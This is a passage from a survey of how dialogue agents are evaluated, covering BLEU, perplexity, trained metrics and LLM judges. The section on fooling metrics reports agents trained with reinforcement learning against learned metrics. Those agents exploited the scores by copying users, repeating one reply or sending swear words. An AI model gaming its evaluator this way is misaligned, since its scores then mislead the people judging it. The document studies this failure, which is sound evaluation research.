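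Still, the best correlation in the table is 0.28, so the metric's ranking accounts for about 8% of the variance in the human ranking. More references would probably not change this much. Gupta and colleagues found that the correlation rose steeply up to three to five references, then slowly, and levelled off at about eight. They suggest collecting more references for questions with more possible answers, such as "What did you do yesterday?", than for questions like "Would you like to dance?" But open-domain dialogue consists mostly of the first kind, and no list covers all the answers to them. As the researchers acknowledge, additional references also raise the scores of dull replies, because a bland reply is more likely to resemble at least one of them.

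Reiter (2026) points out in *NLG Evaluation* that language models now write some texts better than people do, and that it makes no sense to judge such texts by how closely they resemble human ones. If an agent gave Marta a kinder and more useful answer than her friend did, its score would drop wherever the improvements made its wording differ from her friend's.

### Counting variety

Some scores need no reference. Distinct-n measures the variety of an agent's language by dividing the number of different n-grams in its replies by the total number. If an agent answers three different messages with "I don't know", it uses nine words but only three different ones, so distinct-1 is 0.33. Researchers adopted the measure because early neural agents gave such answers so often. Self-BLEU measures variety among several replies to one context by computing the BLEU score of each reply with the others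 as references, so a lower score means more variety.

Neither distinct-n nor self-BLEU checks whether the replies make sense, and a random list of words would do very well on both. Gupta and colleagues had raters pick out the appropriate replies from several by the same agent, then score how much they differed in meaning. Distinct-1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.02 with the raters' scores, and distinct-2 and distinct-3 each had one of −0.13. Self-BLEU did no better. The comparison is a little unfair to distinct-n, which researchers normally compute over a whole test set to catch an agent that says the same thing to everyone. It still seems reasonable for that purpose.

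A variant that uses the references did better. It finds the agent's closest reply to each reference reply, then averages the closeness scores, so an agent does well by covering many of the things people said. With BLEU-2 measuring closeness, its correlation with the raters' scores was 0.21.

### Perplexity

Most agents since the mid-2010s have written a reply one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Perplexity reverses the usual test. The evaluator doesn't ask for a reply but feeds the agent the reply that a person gave, and records the probability that the agent assigned to each token as it came up. For a text of T tokens,

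perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the context and the tokens before it))

Perplexity is the inverse of the T-th root of the product of the probabilities an agent assigns to the T tokens of the reference reply. Suppose two agents read Marta's message about her sister, and her friend's actual reply begins "You must miss her".

| Token | Agent A's probability | Agent B's probability |
|---|---|---|
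| You | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| must | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| miss | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| her | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 10 |

On average, agent B was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and agent A as if it were choosing among four or five. Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1, for an agent that predicts every token correctly with complete certainty.

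Perplexity avoids one fault of word overlap, because an agent can score well while assigning high probability to many other replies, as long as it also assigns a reasonable probability to the one the person chose. But perplexity can't be computed for agents that pick replies from a stored list without assigning probabilities to words. It also depends on the vocabulary, because the next piece of a word is easier to predict than the next whole word. The perplexities of two agents that divide text differently therefore can't be compared directly.

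### The correlation found for Meena

The strongest evidence for perplexity comes from Google's Meena chatbot. Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of it, varying the number of layers, the length of training and the type of network, and measured each version's perplexity on conversations it hadn't seen. People then talked to the versions and rated their replies, and the researchers computed SSA, the average of the percentages of sensible and specific replies. Versions with lower perplexity tended to have higher SSA (R² = 0.93, or a Pearson correlation of about −0.96). The relationship was about as strong when raters judged replies to prepared contexts instead (R² = 0.94).

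This surprised the researchers, who knew how poorly BLEU had done. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had an SSA of 72%. The researchers suggested that lowering perplexity further might bring SSA to the human level of 86%, but they left open whether the trend would continue.

The correlation is real, but it was measured only across versions of one agent, all with the same training conversations, vocabulary and method of choosing replies. Some versions had more training or capacity than others, which can be expected to improve both prediction and conversation. The comparison of perplexity with human ratings could not include Mitsuku or Cleverbot. The correlation is also at the system level, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether a particular reply is good.

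A high correlation is also easier to get when the versions compared vary widely in quality. Dinan and colleagues observe that an untrained model does badly on every automatic metric, and that training it to improve on any of them will raise human ratings too. They find it harder to tell apart models that are already similar. A developer normally has to choose between two such versions, and an R² calculated with much weaker versions included is little evidence of how often perplexity would choose correctly.

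### Same perplexity, different conversations

Perplexity doesn't measure how an agent turns its probabilities into a reply, a step called decoding. Meena draws several complete replies at random, choosing each token according to its probability, and sends the one with the highest overall probability. Raising a setting called temperature makes both rare words, such as names, and mistakes more common.

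Adiwardana and colleagues changed how Meena chose its replies without retraining it. When Meena picked from 20 candidates instead of sending the first reply it drew, SSA on prepared contexts rose by about 10 percentage points. That is a large gain, since the best version scored 72%, only 14 points below people. Perplexity can't have changed, because it depends only on the model's probabilities. Drawing 400 candidates was no better than drawing 20, and the replies were less sensible.

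Two more changes produced the full version of Meena. Sampling only from the 40 most likely tokens, at a higher temperature, raised SSA in live conversation from 72% to 74%. Discarding candidate replies that resembled earlier turns then raised it to 79%. The underlying model's perplexity remained 10.2 throughout.

The most probable reply isn't necessarily a good one either. The researchers asked the same model why it liked the ocean and used beam search, which keeps several partial replies at each step and looks for the most probable complete one. The answers were nearly identical, and most were versions of not liking the ocean but loving it. The random draws included one about snorkelling and studying marine biology in Hawaii.

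Kulikov and Miller (2018) had found the same thing earlier in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*. They trained one model on PersonaChat, with a perplexity of 24.84, and generated its replies in three ways. Greedy search takes the most likely word at every step. Beam search keeps the five best partial replies. The third method, their own, repeats the beam search while avoiding areas it has already explored, which gives more varied candidates. People talked to each version for at least five turns and scored the conversation from 1 to 4.

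The better searches scored higher than greedy search, but they also blocked repeated phrases, which may explain part of the gain. The strategy that did best on the automatic measures, reply probability and variety, was not the one people liked best.

In the BlenderBot comparison described earlier, the full agent and the one without a minimum reply length use the same trained model, so they have the same perplexity. Yet raters who compared their conversations usually preferred the full agent. Smith and colleagues conclude that perplexity doesn't evaluate the replies an agent produces.

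### What the ConvAI2 contest adds

ConvAI2 is the usual counterexample to Meena's correlation. Its 23 teams built agents that played a character from PersonaChat, and the organisers ranked them on the automatic metrics perplexity, F1 and hits@1 (how often an agent picks the real reply out of 20 candidates). Crowdworkers then talked to each of the best teams' agents for four to six turns and rated how much they had enjoyed the conversation from 1 to 4.

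| Speaker | Perplexity | Hits@1 | F1 | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | not reported | 17.1 | 17.8 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.3 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.9 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.0 | not reported | 16.0 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | not reported | 18.4 | 1.60 |
| Person | | | | 3.48 |

Hugging Face won on every automatic metric by a wide margin but came second to Lost in Conversation in human ratings. Dinan and colleagues reread a sample of conversations without knowing which agent was which, and they also preferred Lost in Conversation. A frequent complaint was that Hugging Face's agent asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, it began a reply with a question word 107 times, while people did so 12 times. Perplexity doesn't measure this habit, because it is computed on conversations between two people, which include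 none of the agent's own previous turns. Excessive questioning is only a tentative explanation for the lower human ratings, though, because See and colleagues' most engaging agent also asked far more questions than people do.

The contest is weaker evidence against perplexity than its reputation suggests. The published results omit the winner's perplexity, so we can't tell whether it beat agents with better perplexity. Among the four finalists with both perplexity and enjoyment scores, the two rankings differ only in that Happy Minions and Mohd Shadab Alam swap places. Dinan and colleagues say they had too little data to measure the correlation. The contest is much clearer evidence against hits@1, on which the winner was far behind.

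It seems fair to trust perplexity as Adiwardana and colleagues used it, for quick comparisons during development between versions of one agent that share data, vocabulary and decoding. If any of these differ, or if the versions are close, the developer needs people to talk to each version.

### Where researchers still report these scores

BLEU was still the most frequent automatic metric in conference papers on dialogue from 2020 to 2025, according to Yang and colleagues, and distinct-n was the most characteristic of the field. They call this "metric inertia" and trace part of it to the datasets, which usually supply one reference reply per context and so make overlap the easiest thing to compute. Researchers also rarely explain what the scores are supposed to measure. In a sample of 50 papers, only about one in nine mentions of BLEU or ROUGE did so. Explanations also differed between papers,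 with one using perplexity to measure fluency, another coherence and a third style.

Some 2026 papers still use BLEU and ROUGE-L to evaluate replies. *Self-EmoQ* (2026), a study of agents that speak with emotion, uses BLEU-2, ROUGE-L and counts of distinct n-grams. *Mixture of Decoders for Diverse Dialog Response Generation* (2026) reports distinct n-grams, BLEU and ROUGE-L for an agent with a persona. It cites Liu and colleagues' criticism but responds that these metrics correlate with human judgments in task dialogue. That defence does little to justify using them for casual conversation, and it isn't entirely reliable for task dialogue either. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) gives the example of an acceptable sentence describing the video game Crysis that got a BLEU score of 0.06.

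Overlap with a reference reply is easier to justify when the reply has to contain a specific fact. If the right answer is "Lisbon", a reply without that word is probably wrong. *MemPrivacy* (2026) tests agents that store facts about their users, and compares their answers with reference answers using BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. The study also reports accuracy, though, and the overlap scores add little to it.

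These metrics are less suited to mental health. *Comparing Chatbot Performance Enhanced with Persistent Homology* (2026) scores replies to people seeking counselling by their overlap with a therapist's reply, by perplexity, and by BERTScore, a newer embedding score whose word vectors depend on the surrounding sentence. Two therapists are unlikely to use the same words to the same client, and a single "not" can turn a helpful sentence into a harmful one. Overlap scores are common in medicine generally. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), a review of 113 studies that covers more than dialogue, found ROUGE in 74 of them and BLEU in 60.

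Perplexity is useful in research on programs that imitate users. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) measures a model's perplexity on text written by real users and on text the model itself generated. Low perplexity on its own text and high perplexity on the users' text means that the model is confident but doesn't write as the users do. Perplexity suits this research because the aim is to predict what people say. A dialogue agent instead has to say something people will find worth hearing, which may not be what another person would have said.

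## Do trained metrics predict human ratings better?

Starting in 2017, researchers tried to improve on word overlap by training programs to score replies, using human ratings or large collections of recorded conversations. These trained metrics usually agree with raters more than BLEU does, but their correlation with human ratings of single replies rarely exceeds 0.6. It often drops sharply on agents or conversations unlike those the developers designed them for.

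### Learning from human scores

*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) introduced ADEM, a neural network that predicts human ratings. Crowdworkers rated the appropriateness of 4,104 replies to Twitter messages on a scale of 1 to 5. The replies came from two programs that retrieve existing messages, a neural network that writes its own, and people.

ADEM turns the context, the reference reply and the agent's reply into vectors of 50 numbers each, called c, r and a here. The score is

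score = (cᵀMa + rᵀNa − α) / β

The first term is large when the agent's reply fits the context, and the second when it resembles the reference reply. The matrices M and N define fit and resemblance, and the constants α and β bring the score into the range from 1 to 5. Training adjusts M and N to reduce the squared difference between ADEM's scores and the human ratings. Lowe and colleagues had already trained the part that produces the vectors to write the next message in a conversation, so the ratings were needed only to set M and N.

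On 616 replies to new contexts, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with human ratings, compared with 0.12 for BLEU-2. Before ADEM was trained on the ratings, its correlation was −0.01. When scores and ratings were averaged for each of the four sources of replies, the correlation was 0.95, although four points are too few to establish much.

A developer would want to use ADEM on a new agent, so Lowe and colleagues also left one source out of the training data and tested ADEM on that source's replies. The average correlation dropped to 0.13, and was 0.03 for one of the search programs. Some of the drop is expected, because replies from a single source vary less in quality. Lowe and colleagues still concluded that ADEM generalises to every source except that program, which seems generous.

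ADEM also avoids extreme scores, probably because squared error heavily penalizes extreme scores that are wrong. When someone asked whether the oysters had been worth the wait, a human rater gave the reply "they were!" a 5, and ADEM gave it 3.1.

### Learning from random wrong replies

*RUBER* (2017) combines two scores, neither of which needs human ratings. The first is the similarity between the word vectors of the agent's reply and those of the reference reply. The second comes from a neural network that takes only the message and the reply as input and learns to score the real next reply higher than one picked at random from another conversation. According to *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022), the combined score can be the smaller of the two, the larger, or an average.

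Random replies make training cheap, since any collection of conversations supplies them. A common form of the training penalty is

penalty = max(0, 0.5 − s(real reply) + s(random reply))

where s is the network's score. The penalty is zero once the real reply leads by at least 0.5. Here is an invented example, using Marta's message that her sister has moved out.

| Reply | Part in training | Score |
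|---|---|---|
| "You must miss her. Do you talk often?" | real reply | 0.90 |
| "I'll have the soup, please." | random reply | 0.10 |
| "You must be glad your sister moved back in." | none | 0.85 |

The penalty is max(0, 0.5 − 0.90 + 0.10) = 0, so this example no longer changes the network. The network can achieve this just by checking whether the reply is about family or moving house. The third reply gets the facts backwards but passes the same check. If it had been used as the wrong reply, the penalty would have been 0.45, and the network would have had to learn to tell it from the right one. Randomly chosen replies rarely require this, and they also give the network little reason to detect contradictions, unkindness or dullness.

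Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Engagement*, found this weakness in real data when they tested a newer version of RUBER built on BERT, the language model behind BERTScore. Its relevance score had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings on 300 replies from a simple neural network, most of them off topic, but 0.14 on 300 replies that people had written to the same messages. The metric gave most of the human-written replies high scores, while the raters found some much better than others.

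An obvious remedy is to train on wrong replies that are harder to spot. In an example from Lan and colleagues, the real reply is "I'm an engineer at IBM" and the random reply remarks that somebody is a heavy smoker. The training of their metric, PONE, favours wrong replies that resemble the real one, such as "I used to work as a teacher." With this and other changes, PONE improved on the best earlier trained metrics by 13% on average. But the reply about teaching would be a good answer to a question about someone's career. If a metric learns to mark such replies as wrong, it again gives them low scores for differing from what one person happened to say.

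### Scoring several qualities

A relevant reply can still be boring, so Ghazarian and colleagues trained a separate program to recognise engaging ones. Because few engagement ratings existed for single replies, they took people's ratings of whole conversations from an earlier competition and gave each reply its conversation's rating. Unlike the relevance score, the engagement score worked better on replies written by people than on those from the simple neural network. Its correlation with ratings was about 0.5 on the former and below 0.1 on the latter, perhaps because people rate irrelevant replies low even when they are engaging. On all 600 replies, the average of the two scores had a correlation of 0.61 with ratings, compared with 0.54 for relevance alone.

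*USR* (2020) combines three models and needs no reference reply. A language model hides words in the reply and measures how easily it can predict them, as a test of fluency. A retrieval model, trained much like RUBER's network, estimates whether the reply fits the context. A second retrieval model estimates whether the reply uses a fact that the agent was given. A regression combines these scores into one, and developers can change the weights to favor one quality.

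*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) introduced FED, which involves no training on ratings at all. Microsoft's DialoGPT plays the user. For each quality, the developers wrote follow-up messages that a pleased or a displeased user might send, and FED compares how likely DialoGPT considers them:

FED = log-likelihood of the positive follow-up − log-likelihood of the negative follow-up

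Suppose the agent has replied kindly to Marta. DialoGPT might give "Thanks, that helps" a log-likelihood of −9 and "You're not listening to me" one of −14, so the score is the difference, 5. After the agent asks whether she has any brothers or sisters, the values might be −12 and −10, and the score drops to −2. The method covers 18 qualities, and a developer can add another by writing new follow-ups. It is only as accurate as DialoGPT's predictions of what users will say, which are based on Reddit conversations.

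### Metrics and raters on the same data

A metric's correlation with human ratings should be compared with the agreement between raters, because errors in the ratings limit how high the correlation can be. A metric that measured quality exactly would have a correlation of √R with ratings of reliability R. The table applies this limit to ADEM and to the BERT version of RUBER, which Lan and colleagues tested on 100 replies from each of several agents. The calculation relies on the assumptions that ADEM's kappa behaves like a correlation and that Lan and colleagues averaged their three volunteers' ratings.

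| Metric and replies | Correlation with ratings | Agreement between two raters | Limit for a perfect metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADEM, Twitter | 0.44 | 0.63 (kappa) | 0.79 |
| BERT-RUBER, everyday conversations, older agent | 0.40 | 0.31 (Pearson) | 0.76 |
| BERT-RUBER, everyday conversations, newer agent | 0.48 | 0.43 (Pearson) | 0.83 |
| BERT-RUBER, film dialogue, older agent | 0.32 | 0.41 (Pearson) | 0.82 |
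| BERT-RUBER, film dialogue, newer agent | 0.35 | 0.14 (Pearson) | 0.57 |

In three of the four tests, BERT-RUBER agreed with the volunteers more than they agreed with each other. This comparison favored the metric, because it was compared with the average of three people's ratings. The two metrics reached about 40% to 60% of the limit. In the USR study, agreement between raters was only about 0.3 on one quality, so their disagreement would partly explain a low correlation there.

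### Rankings that change with the data

Developers mostly tested their metrics on ratings they had collected themselves. Yeh and colleagues tested the metrics side by side. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with human ratings of single replies on five of their datasets. METEOR and BERTScore, which need a reference reply, are included for comparison. GRADE is a trained metric that tracks how the topic changes from one message to the next. DEB was trained on wrong replies that people wrote to look plausible.

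| Metric | TopicalChat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| RUBER | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| DEB | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
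| FED | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| Average of all metrics | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

A different metric correlated best with human ratings on each of the five datasets. USR came first on TopicalChat, GRADE on ConvAI2, DEB on DailyDialog and BERTScore on Twitter. PersonaChat's best metric was USL-H (0.52), which combines several models as USR does. METEOR came second on TopicalChat but was useless on DailyDialog. ADEM's correlation was close to zero everywhere except on Twitter, where its training data came from.

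USR's developers collected the ratings for TopicalChat and PersonaChat, and GRADE's developers collected those for ConvAI2 and DailyDialog. Yeh and colleagues found that most metrics did best on the data their developers had used, and suspect that the developers had tuned their designs to it. A metric's performance also depends on the agents being rated. The Twitter replies came from fairly simple neural networks, whose bad replies often consist of irrelevant words, so counting the words shared with a reference reply catches many of them. Better agents write bad replies that are fluent and on topic but wrong for the conversation, and word overlap helps much less in detecting these.

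Nearly all the metrics did poorly on longer conversations. On a dataset of 2,200 conversations between users and strong agents, averaging 27 messages each, no metric reached a correlation of 0.15 with the ratings of whole conversations. FED does better on the task it was designed for. Its Spearman correlation was 0.32 on ratings of whole conversations from its own developers, though DynaEval, a metric trained to recognise well-formed conversations, reached 0.55.

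Averaging all the metrics did surprisingly well, and on TopicalChat and PersonaChat the average beat every individual metric. The metrics' errors probably differ enough to partly cancel out. The average did badly on DailyDialog, where most of the metrics had close to zero correlation with human ratings.

### Finding replies that fool the metric

These correlations come from replies that agents or people happened to write. Other researchers looked for bad replies that score well and found them easily. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019) searched for the replies that ADEM scored highest in 250 cases, and people rated those replies 1.9 out of 5 on average. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) report in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* that removing a reply's punctuation, which hardly changes its meaning, raised ADEM's score in 64% of cases.

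ADEM's formula helps explain the problem. For a given context and reference reply, the score is a weighted sum of the 50 numbers in the agent's reply vector. Any reply whose vector extends far enough in the direction the weights favour gets a high score, whatever the reply says. *Re-evaluating ADEM* suggests that a non-linear formula might work better.

Deriu and colleagues tested metrics that aren't limited to such a formula, and these failed too. They trained BlenderBot with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more common, using each metric's score as the reward. The agent soon stopped conversing and, depending on the metric, copied the user's words, gave everyone the same reply, or filled a fixed template with words from the context. The table shows average scores on PersonaChat. ATT estimates whether a person wrote the reply, and MAUDE was trained to distinguish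 real replies from random ones.

| Metric | People's replies | Exploit | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval part | 0.93 | 0.98 | Tell everyone that it loves music |
| USR, language-model part | 0.27 | 0.85 | Tell everyone that it is a stay-at-home mum |
| USR, combined | 7.51 | 7.54 | Repeat the user's words with small changes |
| ATT | 0.002 | 0.81 | Send exclamation marks and swear words |
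| MAUDE | 0.95 | 0.93 | Ask everyone about their work and free time |

Copying the context without any changes raised USR's combined score to 8.93. (PersonaChat is the safest of the three datasets to quote. In the other two, the printed scores for people match those of one agent on five of the six metrics, which looks like a copying mistake.)

Retrieval and language-model scores are probably vulnerable for the reasons in Marta's example, since a copied message is always on topic and a commonplace sentence is easy to predict. Ordinary correlations did not reveal this weakness. On PersonaChat, USR's combined score had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, and its retrieval part reached 0.61, the best of all the metrics tested. Nie and colleagues' contradiction detector had a similar weakness. Developers who test hundreds of versions and keep the one with the best score are doing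 a milder form of the same search.

### Trained metrics and live conversations

Ji and colleagues compared FED and USR with their own ratings from live conversations, which were highly repeatable for whole agents. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each metric's average score and the average human rating across ten agents. In every row, a positive value means that the metric tended to score agents higher when people rated them better. For "not repetitive", the better agents are those that repeated themselves less.

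| What people rated | FED | USR |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.59 | −0.23 |
| Not repetitive | 0.84 | −0.71 |
| Not robotic | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| Consistent | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Stays on topic | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Interesting | 0.03 | −0.45 |
| Fluent | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Fun | −0.34 | −0.38 |

FED was good at detecting repetitive agents but had little or no value for judging most other qualities. USR gave higher scores to the agents that repeated themselves most. This fits what Deriu and colleagues found, since repetitive agents reuse words from the context, which raises USR's retrieval scores.

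With only ten agents, a correlation between −0.63 and 0.63 can't be distinguished from zero at the 5% level, so most of the table is uncertain. FED was the only metric with a clearly useful result, a correlation of 0.84 with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.96. Its correlation for fun rose from −0.34 to 0.12 when Ji and colleagues used a larger version of DialoGPT, so it would be wrong to conclude that FED gives dull agents higher scores. The word-overlap metrics did worse, with correlations between −0.32 and −0.88 for overall quality.

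### Why the metrics did not catch on

The tenth Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC10), a research competition, set a fairer test. Teams could check their metrics on 14 datasets of human ratings, and the organisers then ranked the metrics on five others. The winner, MME-CRS (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), combines scores for fluency, relevance, topic, engagement and specificity. To train the relevance score, Zhang and colleagues drew ten random replies, sorted them by similarity to the real one, and used the middle one as the example of a wrong reply. This was a compromise, because the least similar replies are too easy to reject and the most similar may be right.

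For each quality that people had rated, they weighted each score in proportion to the square of its correlation with those ratings. For example, correlations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 have squares of 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, so the three scores would get weights of about 76%, 19% and 5%. Scores with a negative correlation got no weight.

MME-CRS won with an average Spearman correlation of 0.31 across 11 sets of ratings, compared with 0.30 for the runner-up and 0.18 for the organisers' baseline. Its correlations ranged from 0.09 for grammar in one dataset to 0.55 for relevance in another. Removing the relevance and topic scores lowered the average to 0.11, while removing specificity made almost no difference. Most of the metric's correlation with human ratings therefore came from judging whether a reply fits the conversation, although it was designed to cover much more.

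The NSF workshop met in 2021, when the contest was under way. In their report, Mehri and colleagues concluded that trained metrics covered too few qualities, generalised poorly and didn't correlate strongly with human ratings, and noted that very few researchers had adopted them. Researchers who report a new metric must also run it on older agents to compare their results with earlier work, so most kept using the familiar scores. The workshop recommended a permanent public ranking of metrics, more varied data and tests of whether metrics can be deliberately gamed. It still considered human evaluation more accurate and saw automatic scores as a supplement to it.

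Researchers then turned to LLM judges, and nearly half of the 2025 papers that Yang and colleagues counted used them. The earlier metric FED was similar in that it used a general conversation model and no rated examples. With an LLM judge, though, the evaluator can describe the quality she wants to measure, whereas with FED she had to invent a complaint that a disappointed user would make.

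## Do language models judge conversations as people do?

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates a conversation by following written instructions. Since 2023, researchers have compared many such judges with human raters and found agreement ranging from nearly perfect to none.

### How a judge produces a score

The prompt, which is the text the model receives, usually contains the conversation, a definition of the quality, a rubric that describes what each score means, and the form the answer should take. An invented prompt for coherence could read:

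> Below is a conversation between a user and an agent. Judge only the agent's messages. A message is coherent if it makes sense after the messages before it. Give 3 if all the agent's messages are coherent, 2 if one isn't, and 1 if several aren't. Explain your decision in two sentences, then write the score on a line of its own.

Suppose Marta tells the agent about her sister, and six turns later the agent asks whether she has any brothers or sisters. A judge that works well cites that question in its explanation and gives a score of 2 on the last line, which a program then copies. The model writes the explanation first because it generates its answer one token at a time, so reasons written after the score couldn't influence it. The evaluator can also ask the model to choose between two conversations, as in ACUTE-Eval, or to answer yes or no.

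Many conversations get the same score on a scale from 1 to 3. G-Eval, a 2023 method for rating generated text with GPT-4, reduces these ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the probabilities of scores 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the final score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.3. An evaluator who can't see the probabilities can run the prompt 20 times and average the results. Averaging can't correct a constant bias, such as a preference for long replies. LLM-Eval, from the same year, saves money by asking for scores on several qualities in a single prompt.

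### Looking for particular faults

In an early test, reported in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 look for nine of the ABC-Eval behaviours in 1,634 replies from 108 conversations. Two rounds of human raters had already labelled these replies. Each prompt contained the conversation so far, the reply, a definition of one behaviour and a yes/no question about it. ChatGPT had to give its reasoning before answering.

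Instructions written for people did not suit ChatGPT, and the examples that had helped human raters made its labels worse. When the prompt asked for labels on a whole conversation at once, ChatGPT often labeled only some of the replies.

The table shows an F1 score for each fault or merit. F1, which ConvAI2 used to measure shared words, here measures how well ChatGPT's "yes" labels match the raters'. The last column compares the two rounds of human labels.

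| Behaviour | ChatGPT | Specialised program | Two rounds of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a false fact | 41 | 16 | 68 |
| Goes off topic | 41 | 28 | 54 |
| Violates common sense | 35 | none | 56 |
| Repeats itself | 33 | none | 59 |
| Lacks empathy | 27 | 13 | 52 |
| Ignores the user | 25 | 25 | 62 |
| Contradicts itself | 21 | 31 | 44 |
| Shows empathy | 19 | 54 | 70 |
| Contradicts the user | 19 | none | 49 |

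ChatGPT matched or beat most of the programs built to detect a single behaviour, but people agreed with each other much more than with ChatGPT. The empathy program got its score of 54 by labelling 1,343 of the 1,634 replies empathetic. Accuracy overstates how well ChatGPT did. It was right about self-contradiction 83% of the time, but the raters found only about 100 self-contradictory replies, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 94% of the time. ChatGPT also labelled 696 replies as ignoring the user, while the raters labelled 170.

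For each behaviour, the researchers read ChatGPT's reasoning in 40 cases where it disagreed with people. The most common problem, in 23% of cases, was poor common sense. For example, when a user said they had no trip planned and the agent wished them a wonderful trip, ChatGPT found nothing wrong. In 14% of cases it missed something said earlier, and in another 14% it applied the definition of the behaviour too broadly. But using ChatGPT to check one conversation for one behaviour cost about $0.02, while human labels cost between $0.29 and $1.96.

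### Agreement in 2025 and 2026

Model judges have improved a great deal since ChatGPT-3.5, and they do best when a person has already decided what a good reply must contain. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong et al., 2025) tested voice assistants on 452 recorded conversations. The people who recorded them wrote yes/no criteria for the last reply, such as not mentioning leather products. Six language models and human graders then applied 1,712 of these criteria to the assistants' replies. Cohen's kappa between model and human ranged from 0.77 to 0.87.

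In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) evaluated assistants that look things up with external tools, such as a sports database, over three related requests. When the judge decided whether the assistant had resolved a request, kappa was 0.68. When it scored five qualities, including relevance and adaptability, on a five-level scale, weighted kappa was 0.53.

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) studies agents that fix software problems by talking to a simulated user. The judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, read 360 whole conversations and scored each from 1 to 3. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.70 for naturalness (how easy the agent was to understand and talk to) and 0.51 for coherence (whether each message followed from the last and all of them together led towards a solution).

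Everyday chat was harder to judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) worked at length on prompts for Claude Opus 4.5, then compared its ratings with those of people on 50 samples from DailyDialog. The correlation was 0.34 for intentionality (presumably whether the reply serves the speaker's purpose) and 0.35 for style. It was above 0.5 for how close the reply was in meaning to the one a person had given, and for whether it contained the same information.

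In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play both counsellor and client in motivational interviewing, a method that draws out a client's own reasons to change. Two raters with a background in clinical psychology scored 120 of these conversations, as did GPT-5-Nano. *MultiTalk* (2026) reports much closer agreement, with correlations of up to 0.90 between scores from Gemma 4 31B and from people on 100 samples from speech models that had taken part in long recorded meetings.

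| Study | What the judge rated | Material | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosai and colleagues | Yes/no criteria | 1,712 grades | Kappa 0.77–0.87 |
| Gholami and colleagues | Whether a request was resolved | Conversations with three requests | Kappa 0.68 |
| Gholami and colleagues | Five qualities | Conversations with three requests | Weighted kappa 0.53 |
| King and Flanigan | Naturalness; coherence | 360 conversations about software | Weighted kappa 0.70; 0.51 |
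| Gandhi and colleagues | Similarity; completeness | 50 samples of everyday chat | Correlation above 0.5 for both |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Intentionality; style | 50 samples of everyday chat | Correlation 0.34; 0.35 |
| Meng and colleagues | Depth; progress | 120 counselling conversations | Pearson 0.37; 0.43 |
| Meng and colleagues | Coherence; naturalness; empathy; adherence to the method | 120 counselling conversations | Pearson 0.10; 0.01; 0.01; 0.11 |
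| *MultiTalk* | Overall contribution to a meeting | 100 samples | Spearman 0.90 |

Agreement seems to fall as judgments become more open-ended, but the rows are not directly comparable because kappa, weighted kappa and correlation can give very different values for the same ratings.

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies because the judge and the conversations stay the same. Language models agreed with people more about whether a request was resolved than about general qualities, and more when comparing a reply with a known one than when judging intentionality or style. The second difference is uncertain. With 50 samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.07 to 0.57 for a correlation of 0.34 and about 0.26 to 0.68 for a correlation of 0.50, so the two overlap.

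How hard a quality is for people to rate can't fully explain how poorly models judge it. The two experts in the counselling study agreed closely about adherence to the method (weighted kappa 0.79), but the judge's scores had almost no relation to theirs. Naturalness was the easier quality for a model to judge in the software conversations but nearly impossible in the counselling ones, perhaps because the faults in the software conversations were more obvious. Some software agents repeated parts of their hidden instructions to the user, and agents built on one model never answered the user in 23–34% of conversations. The counselling conversations were fluent, so the experts were probably reacting to something subtler.

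Obvious faults may also explain the 0.90. The five speech models averaged between 2.5 and 13 points out of 100, compared with 69 for the people in the original recordings. If most of the models' contributions were useless, a judge could get the order roughly right by noticing the few useful ones.

### Two contests

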